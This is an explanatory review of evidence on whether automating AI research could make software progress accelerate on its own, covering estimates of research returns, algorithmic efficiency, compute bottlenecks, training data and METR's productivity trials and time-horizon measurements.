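Changing the measure of effort lowered the estimate for language models from well above 1 to just below it. The new measure has the opposite fault, since it omits the work at universities and other companies that OpenAI builds on. University resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

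Allowing for experimental compute makes a larger difference. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the labour part of research effort can grow. The simplest formula for combining labour and compute then multiplies r by the weight on labour, which is one third. An r of 1.9 becomes 0.6, and 0.96 becomes 0.3. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. That result depends on how well extra labour can replace compute, which is a separate dispute.

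Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which have to exceed 1. Each time research effort doubles, the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply doubles 1.07 times (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52), which is barely above the threshold. The limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles 3.45 times (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

### How fast algorithms improve

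Every estimate of r for language models needs a rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill took their figure of three times a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected test results for over 200 language models and used a statistical model to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger models and datasets. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for this rate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

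Other estimates are mostly higher. Using the method behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a factor of about six a year for the most capable models, and about nine for the models with the most efficient algorithms of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

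These figures differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The estimate of three times a year is for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho's figure includes post-training, which teaches the model to reason through problems and follow instructions. Early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. But companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to establish a reliable trend.

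The estimated rate of progress also depends on the method. The most direct approach is to pick a level of capability and see how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models fall close to any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold improvement in a month, which compounds to more than 200 million times a year.

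Statistical models can use more of the data, but they need more assumptions. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Estimates also differ because researchers attribute different gains to algorithms. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent of its training compute. If researchers count only the small model's compute, efficiency appears to have risen more than thirtyfold, even though someone had to train the large model first. Ho thinks that better data, including data generated by other models, accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

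Some measured algorithmic progress may come from added computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important new algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the gain appears only when companies build larger models.

Still, a severalfold improvement each year is plausible. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies a two- to fivefold improvement each year and doesn't depend on an elaborate statistical model.

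The choice of rate for algorithmic progress has a large effect on r. The table below changes only this rate and keeps Ho and Whitfill's measure of OpenAI's research effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r while compute grows | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 30 times | 3.0 | 0.99 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, r roughly doubles. With compute fixed, r would exceed 1 under this formula only if efficiency improved more than thirtyfold a year, which is within Ho's range but well above his best guess.

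The higher rates include the recent gains from reasoning models, so progress may not have been steady. The figures for effort and efficiency also have to come from the same years. Spending on compute is currently growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Dividing a recent rate of progress by the growth of effort in an earlier period could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

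### What one point of capability is worth

Estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. To find out whether the loop already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition to require that r, multiplied by the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities and by the effect of capabilities on research effort, exceeds 1.

They set r at 1 because efficiency has tripled each year, and staff and compute have each grown at roughly the same rate. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capabilities. This figure comes from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, and assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its compute. A one per cent gain in efficiency therefore adds 0.065 points to the ECI, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

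The effect of capabilities on research effort is almost unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × (effect of one ECI point on research effort) > 1

For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that level, a one per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. This raises research effort by one per cent, which eventually produces another one per cent gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself there.

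Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as fast. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which makes the product of the three numbers slightly under 0.6. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

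Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the figure measures individual speed-up rather than research uplift. With Kwa's weight of 55 per cent for labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only about 2.1. Each ECI point then adds about 5 per cent to research effort, a third of the gain required for the loop.

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r used to calculate it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, and effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The reported 9 per cent would exceed that threshold, but the corrected 5 per cent would not. So Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still too weak holds up reasonably well, but only because the engineers' figure overstates research uplift.

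Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more than the one before, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average also doesn't show this trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight of the 16 points made engineers 1.4 times as fast and the last eight took them from 1.4 to 4 times. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the later points would have been worth about 14 per cent each, almost enough to sustain the loop.

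Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number without relying on self-reported productivity. A more capable model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. Based on a 2023 study of this trade-off, one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. To get the effect on total research effort, they multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

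With the higher figure, that share would have to be just over half for one point to raise effort by 15 per cent, but with the lower figure, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would fall just short of 15 per cent. No company publishes this share. OpenAI has reported that the portion of its research compute used for running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so the share may be rising quickly, though from a very small base. The trade-off also needs a new estimate, because the 2023 study predates the coding agents that researchers now use.

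### From human researchers to automated ones

All these values of r come from periods when people did most of the research and had more chips every year. The software-only path depends on the value of r when AI systems do the research with a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has observed that value.

It is hard to tell from the data how much past progress was due to chips, because staff, compute and efficiency all rose together. Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in US productivity data. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in compute may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, because some algorithms work only in larger models. If so, those discoveries would run out if the number of chips were fixed, and r would fall. But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments.

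Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed his equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Replacing human researchers with AI could multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

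AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous. If intelligence matters much more than numbers, r could be higher than the historical estimates. But if progress is measured in intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably been slower, which would make r lower. Ho and Whitfill know of very little data that could settle this.

Past effort may have caused less of past progress than the estimates assume. Erdil and colleagues note that people may put more effort into a field because it looks promising. In that case, effort and progress are correlated partly because the prospect of progress attracts effort, and adding millions of AI researchers to a field that is running out of ideas would achieve less than the historical data imply.

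Not all of these problems lower r, but fixed compute probably does, and when Ho and Whitfill adjust for it, all their central estimates fall below the threshold. Ho leans towards thinking that AI progress would not accelerate dramatically after automation, because he expects compute to be a strong constraint. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a single year. The historical evidence is too weak to justify being much more confident than Ho in either direction.

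### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data would add little, and they propose three kinds of experiment.

- **Data and algorithms.** A team could train models with older and newer algorithms on older and newer data, and measure how much of the improvement comes from each. If most of it comes from data, r depends on whether AI can produce better data without much more compute.
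- **Compute budgets.** An organisation could assign different amounts of compute to researchers at random and compare how many useful improvements they find.
- **Scale.** Researchers could test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.

The experiment with compute budgets would test the most important correction, Ho and Whitfill's allowance for fixed compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips should multiply research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent. A much larger gain would mean that the correction is too large.

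Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment inside AI companies, in which each team would get random amounts of labour and compute, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A company could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of moving people between teams. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

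Companies could also improve the estimates without any experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

Even good experiments would leave gaps, partly because only a few companies can afford to test algorithms in the largest training runs. Short experiments also wouldn't be enough to measure r, which is the ratio of λ to β. An experiment that lasts a few months can show how much extra researchers add to current progress (λ). But to measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find (β), researchers would have to follow a team with fixed resources until it had used up many of the easier ideas.

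## Whether software can advance without more chips

When Ho and Whitfill adjust for fixed compute, all their central estimates of r fall below 1. The adjustment assumes that extra researchers can partly substitute for chips. It is too large if they can substitute easily, but if they can't substitute at all, software progress would not accelerate by itself even with a high r.

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but it is less clear whether they also make up for a shortage of chips for experiments and training. Tadepalli leaves that question to future research.

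In practice, companies keep buying chips, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But AI labour could grow much faster than the stock of chips. If it grew a hundredfold in a year while the stock of chips tripled, a lack of experiments could still hold research back.

### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. It adds AI researchers until it has 1,000, but buys no more chips.

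If labour can replace compute, the new researchers make each experiment more useful by finding mistakes in the code before a run starts, working out some results from theory and discarding weak ideas early. Research effort might rise more than fourfold. If labour can't replace compute, every idea needs its own experiment. The company has ten times as many ideas but still tests 100 a month, so research effort doesn't rise.

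Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, assuming labour and compute begin with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Upper limit |
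|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to the Jones equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If labour and compute are substitutes, progress becomes explosive when r exceeds 1, as before. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, which is Ho and Whitfill's adjustment. If labour and compute are complements, research effort has an upper limit, so progress becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of people would then make faster and faster progress without help from AI.

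Even without explosive growth, a huge automated workforce could make research much faster unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is well below 1. At an elasticity of 0.9, the two are complements, but research effort can still rise several hundredfold before it reaches its limit.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity measures how much more compute per employee a company will use to keep its costs down when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If relative wages double, the company will use six times as much compute per employee at an elasticity of 2.58, and the same amount at an elasticity of zero.

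The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over the years covered, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

But the companies' largest models also grew. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to that size, the number of near-frontier experiments matters more than the raw amount of compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still shifted spending from staff to compute, as companies do when they can't replace experiments with people. When Whitfill and Wu allow for the size of training runs, their estimate of the elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't permit a negative elasticity, but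 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between raw compute and near-frontier experiments as the measure. They have better data for raw compute, but if it were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

Their weakest data are on research compute. Their only source was a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

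The contrast between the two estimates holds under most changes to the data. With data from DeepMind alone, for example, the elasticities are 2.30 and about zero. But when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices in another way, the estimate for raw compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive.

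### Where the research compute goes

The press report on OpenAI is probably misleading about how much compute goes into experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training compute from research compute, so Epoch AI combines them and gets a total of about $5 billion for 2024. It then estimates the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released around that time. For GPT-4.5, it assumes that between 40,000 and 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. It estimates that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the total. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

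This is nine dollars of other research for every dollar of final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one dollar of other research for every three of final training. Their elasticities would change if the ratio shifted over the decade, but not if their assumption were wrong by the same factor every year.

Two smaller Chinese companies published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs accounted for 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of its computation.

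The spending shares show that experiments are expensive, but not that nothing could replace them. They do show that a lab couldn't solve a shortage of experimental compute by cancelling its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024 and used the chips for experiments, it would have gained only about 11 per cent more experimental compute.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a company can produce a new flagship model without a larger final run. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in the year GPT-5 was released.

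### Cheaper and better experiments

Forethought responds to the objection that compute for experiments is scarce by pointing out that better algorithms let experiments use less of it. The evidence for this is good when the goal stays the same. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold.

However, if experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest model, better algorithms don't let the company run more of them. A company with enough chips for nine full-size experiments can still run only nine because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms make the experiments and the final run more productive by the same factor.

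Forethought's reply therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from much smaller runs. If results from runs using a thousandth of the compute carry over to full-size runs, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But this would be a one-off gain, and Whitfill and Wu show that it leaves the condition for explosive progress unchanged unless AI keeps getting better at learning from small runs.

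AI might also choose experiments better than people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This is some evidence of better judgement, but the comparison doesn't measure how much compute that judgement saves.

Agents working alone have so far run many experiments. In one project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days and kept about 20, which made training roughly 11 per cent faster. Each test took five minutes on one chip, so at the usual rental price of about $2 an hour, all 700 would have cost little more than $100. This kind of trial and error is affordable with small models but not with the largest ones.

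METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks the share was this high partly because its set-up gave the agents constant access to many chips and no reason to use them sparingly.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Some algorithms may be of little use without large training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by training small models. They compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the LSTM, the type it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach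 a modest level of accuracy. Published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, bring the total gain to a factor of about 76.

At a more demanding level of accuracy, the transformer needed only one twenty-ninth of the compute. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the large runs of 2023 and estimate that the total saving rises to a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that saving comes from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other improvements they tested save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

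Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same type of transformer with more compute each year. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer. If the company's training runs stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too.

The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and other advances since 2023. Fogelson, a co-author, adds that the experiments measured how well models predict text, which has no simple relationship with how well they perform useful tasks.

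Cunningham and colleagues use an appendix to work out what could happen if compute stopped growing. In the usual measure of effective compute, better algorithms can always make up for fewer chips. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000. The better algorithms start to pay off only when the company can afford larger runs. If T doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

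In this extreme case, an automated workforce could discover excellent algorithms that would be of no use until more chips arrived. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

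The NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to reach a fixed target in the least training time, provides some evidence for this reply. They cut that time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes by March 2026, a factor of 32 in less than two years. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of about 76 for small runs over eleven years. The speedrun also benefited from techniques that others had already developed and from software that makes better use of the chips. It is strong evidence that people can make small runs much more efficient when they try, but weaker evidence that small runs could produce a model far beyond the current frontier.

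Small experiments have a mixed record as a guide to large ones. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model during training, came out of the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In a prominent failure in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used relatively small runs to work out how to divide compute between larger models and more data, and recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this mistake reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. They also warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. A company that could do only small runs would reject those algorithms.

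### Waiting for training runs

Even if AI researchers had enough chips for experiments, they would still have to wait for each new model to train. If a training run takes three months, researchers who find a year's worth of improvements in a week can't use a model that includes them until the run ends.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also make training faster. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If it splits each gain equally between the two, it needs a ninefold improvement in efficiency to cut a three-month run to one month, and the new model also gets three times as much effective compute.

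Companies can also avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase. This supports the reply, but the gains were on particular tasks, and a company may run out of improvements once it has added the best ones to the same model.

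The wait for training looks like a smaller obstacle than the shortage of experiments. The wait delays the start of each round of improvement, while having fewer experiments could reduce what researchers discover in every round.

### Progress in data

Like Ho, Millidge (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025) attributes much algorithmic progress to better training data. Qwen3, a 2025 family of Chinese models, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, computer code and questions like those in the benchmarks.

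Millidge relies on experience in the field and admits having no detailed evidence. Millidge proposes much the same test of data against algorithms as Ho and Whitfill. Comparisons of public datasets give the argument some support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the study's own dataset was about ten times as efficient. But filtered web pages are only part of the data Millidge means.

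If Millidge is right, software progress without more chips depends on whether AI can produce better data. Much of the recent data came from people. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. AI companies also buy practice environments, such as copies of shopping websites, in which agents learn by trial and error. They have paid doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and better algorithms don't give them more human experts.

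AI could take over some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to give only a one-time boost, but they think AI systems could help design practice environments for later models. Better algorithms may also reduce how much data a model needs, and Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed most past algorithmic progress to this effect.

Outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, there is much less evidence that AI can replace experts. Generating data with AI also uses chips, and is already part of the research compute in Epoch AI's figures. Millidge thinks the need for so much hand-made data suggests that current models lack an essential ability to learn, and now considers slow progress slightly more likely than before.

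### Improvements within reach of AI agents

More AI researchers might not help much even if chips and data were plentiful. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value, and current agents can find 30 of them. Every $1,000 spent on agents finds half of the remaining improvements that agents can find. People can find all 100, but finding half of those that remain costs $10,000.

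| Spending | Improvements found by agents alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 7 |
| $2,000 | 23 | 13 |
| $5,000 | 29 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 50 |

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the share of improvements still to be found is

h · e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) · e^(−aX)

where h is the share within the agents' reach (0.3 in the example), X is spending on people and Y is spending on agents. The constants a and b set how quickly people and agents find improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does nothing for the improvements beyond their reach.

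The company in the example does best if it spends just under $2,000 on agents and then switches to people. Running the same agents again would find very little. Progress jumps when the company first uses the agents, then returns to the rate that people can sustain. A more capable model can get further, which produces another jump. If new models are released often, these jumps could look like smooth acceleration to outsiders, even though each one soon ends.

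This differs from the growth models, in which AI either makes people more productive or replaces them completely. It also means that an agent's early results are a poor guide to what a million copies could do. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that current evidence fits this pattern, because agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

METR's speedrun test supports the model. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of work to make training 1 per cent faster. It then spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated that people could have achieved as much with between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. With $3,000, people would have made training a little over 1 per cent faster. METR studied only one problem, and it tested agents working alone, so people working with agents might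 do much better.

More capable models got further. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. People can also make discoveries that give agents new improvements to look for, but the model does not account for this.

Agents could still set off a self-sustaining acceleration. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, this happens if the improvements that one generation finds raise the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase. That requires enough undiscovered improvements just above the current agents' reach. METR could look for them by repeating the speedrun test with each new model and checking whether the gains grow. Each test would need a fresh problem or the same starting point, because otherwise earlier agents would already have taken the easiest improvements.

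## Experiments, task tests and surveys of research speed

To estimate the strength of the AI feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on Anthropic engineers' reports of their own speed, which people often misjudge. The best alternative is an experiment that randomizes when people may use AI. Testing what AI can do alone or surveying its users is cheaper, but inferring the speed of research from the results takes more assumptions.

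### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 21 and 56 per cent faster. The larger gain was in writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of AI training data. Other studies followed programmers in their ordinary work but measured output by counting lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or by leading people to split one change into several.

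To avoid both problems, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers to do real work on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When the toss allowed AI, they could still choose not to use it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

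Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. After reading a description of the trial, experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The developers were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

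Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help.
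- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI made too many mistakes.
- It lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Several of these would matter much less in a new project or in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result there. The models tested are also long out of date. The more lasting finding is that experienced people can use AI for weeks and still be wrong about whether it makes them faster or slower.

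### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI now reduced task time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

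The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will find that AI has no effect.

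METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. It wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest a material speed-up but that this type of trial has become unreliable. Selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and they may be the best guide to what happens inside an AI company.

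### Comparing one model with another

Studies can avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving AI to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a model (gave a finished model some further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

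Nobody could hold back tasks in this design, and the task is closer to AI research than fixing bugs in an open-source project. But the pilot covers only one task, and it is of the kind AI tends to do best, where a computer can score the result. The pilot also leaves out the gain from having any AI at all. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.2 times as fast as without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them down, Fable 5 would make them less than 1.8 times as fast.

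Still, a gain of 1.8 from one model to a later one is large compared with anything in the two earlier trials. Those trials are weak evidence about the models that AI companies use now.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known test, introduced by Kwa and colleagues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), measures AI working alone. Tadepalli used its time horizons to estimate the shrinking human share of research. Horizons are measured in human working time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster.

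To calculate the horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50 per cent. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

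Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and they have probably grown faster since. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. For a planning exercise in March 2026, METR (2026) imagined a model with a horizon of about 200 hours, 17 times that of the models available in February, which implies that the February models had a horizon of about 12 hours. The increase over those ten months gives a doubling time of just under four months, although two points are not enough to establish a trend.

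In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had too few difficult tasks, even though METR (2026) had enlarged it in January from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. When a model completes almost all the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on how it does on a few of the longest ones. METR soon described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

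Long tasks are expensive to add because people have to complete them first. At $150 an hour, it would cost $45,000 to have three people do one 100-hour task, and some of them might give up. METR takes some of its tasks from a collection called *HCAST*. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that METR's times for difficult tasks are probably too short, because METR averaged only the successful attempts. People doing the timed attempts could drop tasks when they got stuck, and most had to stop after eight hours. Nobody completed the contributor's own task in a timed attempt, and METR's estimate for it relied mainly on the hours one tester reported.

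METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the people it hires start each task with little background. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. If either error were the same for all tasks, it would change every model's horizon by the same proportion and not affect the growth rate. But the error the contributor describes grows with task difficulty, so it would make recent growth look slower than it was.

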